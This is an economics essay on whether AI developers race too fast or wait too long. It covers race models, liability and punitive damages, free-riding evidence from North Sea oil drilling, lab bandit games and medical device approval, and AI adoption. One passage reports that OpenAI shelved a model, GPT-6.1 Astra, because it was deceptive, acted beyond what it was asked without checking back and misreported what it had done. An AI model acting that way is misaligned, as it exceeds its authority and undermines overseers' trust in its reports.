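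A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system has an 88 percent chance of being safe instead of 90, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, coming second is $236 billion worse than going first, up from $36 billion. The more such a developer fears a catastrophe, the more it hurries. Two developers can both reason this way, although at most one of them can be the safer one.

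### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people competed in a simple race. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Each Unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group.

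The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high in the round after they saw their opponent choose it. This is the best-supported finding, and it fits the idea that what people expect of a rival matters more than the size of the danger.

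The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so participants who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

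The experiment also had no comparison group without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Because a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, the experiment tested the incentive to win without the danger that one competitor's risk could harm others.

### Slowing down only together

The heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Hassabis answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

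In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei treated the two kinds of caution differently. Anthropic would immediately and on its own give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limiting the speed of progress, however, would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. It would eventually also require an agreement with authoritarian governments. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

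If these executives mean what they say, they believe the danger is high compared with the profit from continuing. In *Racing to Ruin*, only firms that believe this would stop if their rivals did, and firms that saw little danger would race whatever their rivals did.

Developers' calls for a slowdown may have less flattering explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve a leader's head start. That incentive does less to explain why companies that were behind would support a slowdown, although they too might like to spend less on the race. A company also gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if everyone else did, as long as nobody expects that to happen.

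Amodei adds that competition can make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. It is plausible for practices such as publishing risk reports, which are a small burden compared with losing a lead, but less plausible for months of delay.

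#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, keep an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit speed.

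Gan applied the racing model to the accord and found that it would not slow the developers, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might persuade them to do more safety research, but they would also speed up, which would cancel part of the benefit. If all three developers raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise the share for stronger models from 50 to 75 percent, taking both increases from the share that serves customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would be about 4 percent if they made the same safety effort under a common rule on pace.

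A promise by one developer to slow down would not achieve much either. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would bring.

Gan concludes that even a pledge by all three would fail because each would gain by breaking it, but this depends on developers choosing a pace once and sticking to it. When firms can see a rival speed up and respond, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mutual restraint can last if the danger is great enough. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes could help by exposing a broken pledge sooner. An agreement on speed might break competition law, so its absence from the accord does not prove that the companies would reject one.

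### Why this may not apply to ordinary products

Someone who thinks AI products reach the public too slowly can accept nearly all of this, because it concerns the development of stronger models. News reports sometimes blurred the distinction between development and deployment. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a call for companies to slow their "rollout of increasingly powerful tools", which sounds like a call for slower deployment.

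In Gan's model, people who use current AI would gain from slower development. Customers get 45 percent of computing power while the developers race and almost 95 percent under the common rule, but they wait years longer for better models.

Development and deployment are harder to separate for the newest models, because a developer usually has to deploy a leading model to profit from its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a gap between a firm's internal progress and its public products, and with that gap a new capability earns money only once the firm deploys it. A company that hurries to train the strongest model therefore also has good reason to hurry its release.

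With ordinary products, the shared hazard mostly disappears. A faulty tax agent harms its users and perhaps some bystanders, but it does not destroy the developer's rivals. The prize for being first remains, since the first company to sell a good agent may take customers from the rest. This can cause too much haste even when nobody fears a catastrophe. The strength of that motive depends on how long customers stay with the first supplier and how quickly rivals can copy the product, both of which vary widely between products.

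## The case that developers are too slow with some products and too fast with others

Developers may wait for one another with some products and race with others. Amodei, who fears both dangerous models and delayed medicines, comes close to this view. If so, a company might shelve a useful medical tool while rushing out a general-purpose model that endangers everyone. A policy that slowed the whole industry would then curb the rush to release dangerous models but further delay useful tools.

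### When a developer releases a product

Let *B* be the total benefit a product would bring, *H* the expected harm, *c* the developer's capture share of the benefit, *ℓ* its liability share of the harm, and *P* any prize for arriving first. A developer that cares only about money releases the product when

*cB* + *P* > *ℓH*

Society gains from the release when *B* > *H*. This comparison leaves out the prize because, in the examples below, rivals lose exactly what the developer gains from it.

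A hypothetical tool that helps hospitals around the world find tumours on scans would do $100 billion of good and $20 billion of expected harm, mostly through missed tumours. The developer would keep a tenth of the benefit, pay for 80 percent of the harm and win no prize. It would expect to gain $10 billion and pay $16 billion, so it would hold the tool back, even though releasing it would leave society $80 billion better off.

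A hypothetical frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, would also do $100 billion of good, and its developer would again keep a tenth. But being first would bring the developer another $50 billion, and it would pay for only 5 percent of the expected $400 billion in harm. The developer releases the model because it expects to gain $60 billion and pay $20 billion, while society has an expected net loss of $300 billion.

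| Billions of dollars | Developer's gain | Developer's expected bill | Developer's choice | Value of release to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | 10 | 16 | Hold back | +80 |
| Diagnostic tool that rivals can copy | 6 | 16 | Hold back | +110 |
| Frontier model, expected harm 400 | 60 | 20 | Release | −300 |
| Frontier model, expected harm 40 | 60 | 2 | Release | +60 |

The last row changes only the expected harm. The developer acts as before, but society now gains 60. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the two harm figures correspond to a 4 percent and a 0.4 percent chance of one, and release benefits society if the chance is below 1 percent. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten, so two people can agree about what the developer did and why but disagree about whether it was reckless.

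These tests compare releasing a model now only with never releasing it. With an expected harm of 40, releasing it today is better than never releasing it. But if six more months of testing would halve the harm and reduce the benefits by 5, waiting would be worth 15 more than releasing today, so a release today would still be too early.

The second row adds an information spillover. Suppose other companies learn to build better tools by watching this one in use, which is worth another 30 to them and their patients. They also copy the tool, which cuts the developer's profit from 10 to 6 and passes the other 4 to rivals and customers. Release is now worth 110 to society instead of 80, but the developer has less reason to release the tool because it falls short of breaking even by 10 instead of 6.

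### How much of the benefit developers keep

The best-known estimate of the share of benefits that innovators capture is lower than a tenth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of technological advances in American business between 1948 and 2001, while nearly all the rest went to consumers. Innovators started with about 7 percent, and competition reduced that share by roughly a fifth each year.

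Nordhaus inferred profits above the normal return on investment from figures for the whole economy. The estimate is an average across many industries, and some products earn far more. It also leaves out the income that repays the cost of an invention, which matters when a company decides whether to release something it has already built. If the diagnostic tool cost $8 billion to develop, including a normal return for investors, and would earn $10 billion, its extra profit of $2 billion is only 2 percent of the $100 billion benefit. But the developer has already spent the $8 billion, so it would give up the full $10 billion by shelving the tool. Its capture share can therefore be 10 percent in the release decision even if it is 2 percent by Nordhaus's measure.

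The examples don't depend much on the capture share. At 2.2 percent, the tool's developer compares 2.2 with 16 and the frontier developer compares 52.2 with 20, so neither decision changes. The difference between the two products comes mostly from the prize and the liability share.

### Why liability shares differ

If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the hospital still has the scan, the patient can sue, and a court can set damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that people will be able to trace many AI harms to a particular system and company, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases. But Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is difficult to trace.

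Even for an ordinary injury, someone other than the developer may have to pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that US courts have few precedents for dividing liability between the company that builds an AI system and the business that uses it. Allen (2026) explains in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that AI suppliers also cap their liability by contract, which leaves more of the risk with their business customers. Moving liability from the developer to its customers can make the customers more cautious instead. If the tool's developer pays for 30 percent of the harm and hospitals pay for 50 percent, the developer compares a gain of 10 with an expected payment of 6 and wants to sell. But the hospitals expect to pay 10 for harm, so they will buy only if they keep more than 10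 of the benefit after paying for the tool.

Catastrophes are different because no company could pay for one. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability as a deterrent. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on keeping it safe, because the company cannot lose more than it owns.

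The frontier developer's 5 percent liability share can arise in the same way. If the developer owns $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, it can pay for at most 5 percent of the damage. If the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion instead, the expected harm to society would double, but the developer's expected bill would stay the same. The developer would also pay nothing if the catastrophe left nobody alive to sue.

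The race for market share may matter at least as much as inability to pay for accidents in making AI companies hurry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected inability to pay to be the main problem. But based on figures from mid-2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups probably could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents.

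The prize matters a great deal in the example. Without it, the frontier developer would compare 10 with 20 and hold the model back when the expected harm is 400. But Trout's calculation applies to bad accidents at rich companies. Even the richest of them is judgment-proof for a loss in the trillions, since $20 billion is only a five-hundredth of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### Why one liability rule does not suit both

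It might seem that developers should simply pay for all the harm they cause. With full liability, however, the diagnostic tool's developer would compare 10 with 20 and be even more reluctant. The release condition matches society's test, whatever the expected harm, when

*ℓ* = *c* + *P*/*B*

This gives a liability share of 10 percent for the diagnostic tool and 60 percent for the frontier model. A law that raised every developer's share would therefore move one decision in the right direction and the other in the wrong direction. The CLAIM Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Its effect on the pace of deployment would depend on which products attracted the lawsuits. Determining how strongly liability discourages useful products in practice requires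 empirical evidence.

A low liability share also weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a check on the diagnostic tool would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm. A developer that pays for 10 percent of the harm would save only $500 million by doing the check, so it would skip the check.

A negligence rule can ease this conflict. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Under negligence, the diagnostic tool's developer could do the check, avoid liability for the remaining harm and release the tool at a profit. But Shavell notes that negligence lets people engage too often in activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, because they don't pay for the remaining harm. That makes it a poor rule for the frontier model. Negligence also requires a court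 to know what adequate care is, which is hard for a new kind of product.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Courts cannot collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so they would have to charge developers for the risk beforehand. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been far worse, its developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm done.

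In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. If using the system had carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. If that value is eight billion lives at $10 million each, the developer would owe $80 billion.

The formula for dividing this sum among the victims appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where *N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for:

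punitive award = *N* × (victim's damages / total damages) × (victim's elasticity / average elasticity)

Elasticity measures how closely an injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk. A patient with 1 percent of the total damages would receive $800 million if the injury had average elasticity, and $400 million if it had half that elasticity.

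The formula is meant to reward developers for reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer that prevents half of the visible accidents but leaves *N* unchanged still owes the same total in punitive damages. It avoids paying only if it prevents all of them. Weil acknowledges that companies might try to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. If a catastrophe came without smaller accidents first, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages.

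The awards can also exceed what the developer is able to pay, which is the problem they are meant to solve. In the frontier example, a 4 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe makes *N* about $400 billion, which is most of what the developer owns. If there is only a one-in-four chance that a smaller accident happens first, the award after that accident would have to be $1.6 trillion for the developer to expect to pay $400 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. At a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe, the award would be $160 billion, which it could pay. So the proposal looks most useful for risks that are serious but not extreme.

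US law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent lets them make a company pay for a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation. He also wants strict liability for a class of AI harms and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that lawsuits are useful where people deploy and use AI, but considers them ill-suited to frontier development, partly because judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the safety standards. Lawsuits also don't address the harm a developer does when its progress leads rivals to take less care. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil says it would be neither fair nor practical to make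 the developer pay for that harm.

A regulator could also take the money before deployment. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the regulator holds a deposit and returns it only if the system proves safe. In the earlier example, where going first was worth $36 billion more than coming second and the system had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, a deposit of more than $360 billion would remove the advantage. Few developers could raise that much, and insurance would not make up the difference at present. Allen reports that OpenAI can apparently get only about $300 million of cover.

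Rules like these can also keep out the wrong companies. Shavell describes a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000, whose owner would gladly pay that much but doesn't have the $2 million in assets that a rule might require. A small company with a good diagnostic tool could be in the same position if the government set one minimum asset rule for all AI.

### When both products run on the same model

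The most serious objection to treating the products differently is that the diagnostic tool may run on a frontier model, in which case holding back the model would also hold back the tool. Many ordinary AI products send their users' requests to a general-purpose model built by another company.

With an expected harm of 400, releasing the model and the tool together leaves society 220 worse off. Blocking both is then better, even though patients lose the 80 the tool would have brought. A way to release the tool without the model would therefore be worth 80.

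Sharing a model also makes the tool itself more dangerous. Allen warns that a single defect could spread to thousands of businesses at once, for example as a repeated error in medical diagnoses. Each injury would still be ordinary, but the total damages could exceed what the model's developer can pay. The tool's liability share would then fall as its expected harm rose, and its developer might no longer be too cautious.

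A developer can, however, control who uses a model, what they use it for and how many users it has. A hospital can use a diagnostic tool over the internet without having a copy of the model. The tool can accept only scans and return only a report, and the developer can start with ten hospitals before offering it to a thousand. Some products also don't need the newest model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares several ways of releasing a model that could help both attackers and defenders. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor its use and cut off some users, though users may find ways around its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish the weights can first give a copy to chosen defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software.

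Restricting access can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a comparable model by other means, such as theft or a foreign release, while defenders need about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a comparable model and the defenders have a 50 percent chance. These waiting times are assumptions, but they show why withholding a model from everyone can be worse than a restriction that lets defenders use it.

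Early access helps only if the defenders act on it in time. If they take six months on average to put protections in place, and the public release comes after six months, they finish before both the release and the attackers a little over half the time.

Separate controls work best when the danger comes from what customers do with a model. They do little when a model is dangerous during training or testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hospital tool that needs a new frontier model gives developers a reason to train one. Limits on how widely a product is deployed also protect less against misuse than against ordinary faults. Ten hospitals will see about a hundredth of the errors that a thousand would, but a single malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster.

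Developers also have a reason to resist these controls. In the example, a full release of the frontier model brings its developer a net gain of 40, most of which comes from the prize. A developer that served only hospitals would lose much of that prize to any rival that served everyone.

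## Whether firms wait for rivals in practice

Outsiders can't easily tell a company that is waiting for a rival to go first from one whose product isn't ready. Researchers have therefore looked for free-riding in settings where records show who could have acted, who did, and what they learned. The most detailed evidence comes from oil exploration.

### Oil companies with neighbours

A company that drills an exploration well learns about the rock under its licence area, and so do any neighbours who hear the result. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, measured how much this slowed drilling in the UK's part of the northern North Sea between 1964 and 1990. Companies held licences for blocks of seabed about 22 by 18 kilometres and could keep a well's results confidential for about five years, though news could leak through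 shared staff, contractors or investors.

A rival's successful well nearby made a company more likely to drill, and a dry one made it less likely. These effects were 20 to 50 percent as large as those of the company's own wells. Companies also drilled more where they held more of the surrounding blocks, and so had less to gain from waiting for somebody else. That could be because they collected licences where they expected oil. But Hodgson also found that a company drilled less after the government licensed more nearby blocks to its rivals, which is harder to explain without free-riding.

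Hodgson estimated the cost with a model in which each company decides every month whether to drill and whether to develop a block for production. Each company has some chance of seeing each rival's result, and a 64 percent chance best fits the drilling records. Hodgson then simulated the same period again under different conditions. Industry surplus means oil revenue minus exploration and production costs, in 2015 dollars, for the companies and the government together.

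| | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Industry surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions as estimated | 1,554 | 34 | $42 billion |
| No reason to wait for rivals | 1,675 | 56 | $65 billion |
| All results shared, drilling plans unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | $52 billion |
| All results shared, companies maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | $82 billion |

Removing free-riding raises the surplus by 52 percent. In this simulation, each company believes that its rivals will never drill again and that hidden results will stay hidden, so it has no reason to wait for their results. Companies explore about a year and a half earlier. They drill only 8 percent more wells, but they find the good blocks sooner and stop delaying their development.

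Perfect information flow, where companies see every result but keep drilling as if they still expected to miss a third of them, raises the surplus by 24 percent. Companies learn faster and waste fewer wells on areas that a rival already knows to be empty.

A regulator can't add these two gains together, because companies have more reason to wait for their neighbours if they know every result will become public at once. Keeping results secret for longer reduces that incentive, but companies then drill more dry holes in the same places. Hodgson finds that the five-year confidentiality rule was worse than either a longer or a shorter one. Extending it to seven and a half years would have raised the surplus somewhat, and abolishing it would have raised the discounted surplus by 28 percent.

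The second of those estimates is shaky. In another of Hodgson's simulations, companies see all results and adjust their drilling plans, and the discounted surplus falls by about 12 percent. Companies learn one another's results immediately in both simulations, so the two estimates should agree. Because they don't, it is unclear whether full disclosure would have helped. The same doubt applies to any rule requiring AI developers to publish how their products perform in use, since such a rule would help rivals learn but also reward them for waiting.

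No policy could deliver the 52 percent gain either, because none could make companies believe that their rivals had stopped drilling for good. The surplus also leaves out consumers' gains and environmental damage, so it is narrower than the efficiency benchmark.

In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied American leases in the Gulf of Mexico sold between 1954 and 1980. A company lost its lease if it had not started drilling within five years, and this deadline makes waiting easier to see. The rate at which companies began drilling leases they had not yet drilled fell for most of the five years, then jumped just before the deadline. One would expect this if each company held off in the hope that a neighbour would drill first, then stopped waiting as the deadline approached.

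The pattern was similar in areas with few leases and areas with many. If the companies had coordinated, they would have finished sooner in the areas with few leases. Of the leases sold up to 1969, 29 percent expired before anyone drilled a well. Some of the decisions not to drill were sensible, because the owners had by then seen what their neighbours found.

An oil company that waits still has its block, because the licence keeps rivals out until it expires, but an AI developer that waits can lose customers to rivals. Oil exploration therefore shows how costly free-riding can be when moving first brings almost no advantage.

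### A laboratory test

Oil companies may delay for reasons that researchers cannot see, but an experiment can hold those reasons constant. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, recruited 100 people at a university in Sydney to play a version of the two-armed bandit game in groups of two or three. Each second, a player used either a safe option, which gave 10 points, or a risky one, which had an even chance of being good. A risky option gave nothing unless it was good, in which case it gave 2,500 points at random times, about once every 100 seconds of use, or 25 points a second on average. Games lasted two minutes on average, and players could see each other's choices and results.

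In half the groups, the risky option was either good for all members or bad for all members, so they could learn from one another's results. In the other half, whether the option was good was drawn separately for each member, so the others' results were uninformative. In theory, a player benefits from free-riding when a run without a success has lowered the chance that the option is good to between about 35 and 23 percent. Above that range, a player should use the risky option whatever the others do.

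| Share of time on the risky option | Could learn from the others | Could not learn from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, when free-riding pays | 51% | 78% |
| Groups of three, when free-riding pays | 51% | 78% |
| Pairs, at better odds | 68% | 90% |
| Groups of three, at better odds | 63% | 93% |

People who could learn from others held back. They also held back when the odds were better and even a selfish player had no reason to wait. In pairs, the gap was significantly wider when free-riding paid, but in groups of three it was not. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have been trying to free-ride but misjudged when to start. Many people may also simply like to let somebody else try first.

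Usually at least one player used the risky option. In pairs that could learn from each other, exactly one player was using it for 63 percent of the time before the first success, compared with 20 percent in the other pairs. Players switched back and forth, which looks more like taking turns than a complete standstill.

The free-riders still earned more than people who had nobody to learn from. Pairs averaged 1,236 points against 1,031, though that difference was not quite significant at the 5 percent level, and groups of three averaged 1,420 against 981. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that two players who free-ride as theory predicts should still get more than 70 percent of the extra earnings from full cooperation, and three players more than 60 percent. So information spillovers can make everyone better off even when they make everyone too slow. Like the theory it tests, the game included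 no prize and no harm to outsiders, and the stakes were small, at about 24 Australian dollars a person.

### The first device through the regulator

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the US regulator spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than those that followed. That implies roughly 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. According to its conference abstract, the study covers 1977 to 2007 and compares each pioneer with the first follower.

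Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but they fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports a drop of about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, for companies that applied after the regulator had issued guidance on nine devices. Before the guidance, neither side knew which data the company should collect or how the regulator should judge it.

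Early guidance avoids the conflict Hodgson found in oil because it removes much of the burden of going first without withholding information from anyone.

Whether companies actually waited for others to apply first is less certain. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market, and finds that small companies are less likely to be pioneers. They may be waiting for others to go first, or they may be unable to afford to go first themselves. The data cover only devices that won approval, so they exclude any device that nobody submitted because everyone was waiting. In an online discussion of the early results, Stern (2013) agreed that being first brings commercial advantages, which would offset some of the cost. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the regulatory process favours the pioneer.

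The finding is directly relevant to some AI products because, as Stern notes in a chapter on medical AI, a large and growing number of AI tools for diagnosis and treatment count as medical devices. The developer of a new kind of scan-reading tool could face the same extra months awaiting approval, which a general chatbot does not need.

### AI developers

The public record contains several AI products that developers held back, but little sign that they were waiting for a rival's results.

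On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

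OpenAI found these faults by testing its own model, so it did not need to watch a competitor's launch to learn about them. Nor was the company generally slow to release models at the time. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI probably lost less by shelving the next model because it already had a strong new one on sale. A free-riding company would be unlikely to admit it, but OpenAI's stated reason is specific and sufficient to explain the cancellation.

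OpenAI's written rules tie most release decisions to its own assessment of the danger. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that crosses the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced those risks. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The only provision about rivals in the 2025 version of the framework says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A company that used such a clause would release its model soon after a competitor, just as a free-rider would. But it would be responding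 to a change in existing risk, and it might have learned nothing about whether its own product would succeed. The order in which two companies launch is therefore weak evidence of free-riding.

Google's conduct before ChatGPT comes closer to waiting for a rival. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which it began opening to the public in March 2023. So Google had held back a kind of product it could build, and moved quickly once a competitor had shown that people wanted one.

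Even here, free-riding is only one possible explanation. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. That would be a reason for caution even if Google had no rivals to learn from. ChatGPT's release gave Google information about demand, but it also gave Google a reason to hurry, because it threatened the company's search business. Both came on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered more.

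### Companies that use AI

A company that buys AI has a reason to wait that involves no rivals at all, which is that next year's AI will be better. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. The yearly benefit is *Akm*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the firm's skill at using AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI available. Full deployment costs *I*, which the firm cannot get back. A firm that deploys now builds its systems around today's model, so it captures only a fraction *ρ* of later improvements, but its skill grows by *d*. If today's values are *k*₀ and *m*₀, the expected quality next year is *μ*, and *δ* is the discount factor, deploying now is worth

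*Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + *δA*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*₀)]

A firm that waits can see how good the AI has become and then deploy it only if doing so is profitable. A firm that runs a pilot can still make the same choice. The pilot costs money and brings in no income, but it improves the firm's skill before the decision.

In one of Tewari's examples, full deployment costs 2 units and the firm expects AI to improve by 80 percent. If the firm would capture a fifth of that improvement, a pilot is worth 0.12, waiting 0.01 and immediate deployment −0.10. If it expects a 140 percent improvement, immediate deployment becomes slightly profitable, at 0.02, but the pilot is worth 0.73. Here, faster progress makes AI more valuable and also strengthens the case for delaying full deployment. A firm with more adaptable systems, which would capture four-fifths of the 80 percent improvement, should deploy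 immediately, because that is worth 0.36 and is its best choice.

Nobody has fitted these illustrative figures to real firms, and Tewari works for a company that invests in AI. The model also includes rivals only as an optional cost of entering late, which makes waiting less attractive. It still shows why slow adoption need not be a market failure. A firm that waits to avoid rebuilding its systems a year later may be moving at the efficient pace, even though its customers go without the benefits in the meantime.

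The surveys and official statistics that Tewari cites show AI use spreading quickly, but unevenly across firms of different sizes, sectors and management practices. Tewari also cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used assistant appeared in late 2022. They interpret the cuts as a sign that firms value the option to wait. The cuts fit the model, but they would also fit firms waiting to see how their competitors fared.

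### How to detect free-riding among AI developers

To identify free-riding, researchers would need to know when each product was ready as well as when it went on sale. They could then look at how developers respond when a rival is about to launch something similar. A free-riding developer would wait to see how well the rival's product did before deciding what to do, while a racing developer would hurry. A developer whose own model had failed a safety test would hold it back however well the rival's product did.

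Launch timing would still be hard to interpret, because a new technique often reaches several companies at once, and their launches would bunch together even if none of them was watching the others. Researchers would need an event that changed what a company could learn from its rivals without changing its own product, as the licensing rounds did in the North Sea. A rule requiring public reports on how deployed systems perform could do this if it covered only some products. If developers do free-ride on their rivals' experience, those covered by the rule should then wait longer to launch.

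Developers publish launch dates and many test results for the models they release. They rarely disclose when a product was ready, what they knew about rivals' products when deciding whether to launch, or which products they dropped. Their internal launch reviews presumably record much of this, but no public data set does.

Medical AI is the most promising place to start looking for this behavior, because the US regulator publishes the dates and categories of the devices it approves. Researchers could check whether applications for a new kind of AI tool cluster after the first approval, and whether published guidance leads companies to apply sooner. They would still miss any tool that was never submitted because every company was waiting for another to go first.

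## Whether liability suppresses useful products

A product that a company shelves for fear of lawsuits is as hard to detect as one it shelves in the hope that a rival will go first. But lawsuits are public, so researchers can compare what companies did before, during and after them.

People who think liability holds back useful products fear that a company may drop a product that would do more good than harm, like the hypothetical diagnostic tool, and that a suit against one company may scare off others that did nothing wrong. In 1990 the economist Michael Porter wrote that product liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The best evidence on both fears comes from medical devices.

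### Suppliers that stopped selling

In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing a mass of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a plastic used in the implants. Each implant contained five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from it in all. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the suits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced many similar claims.

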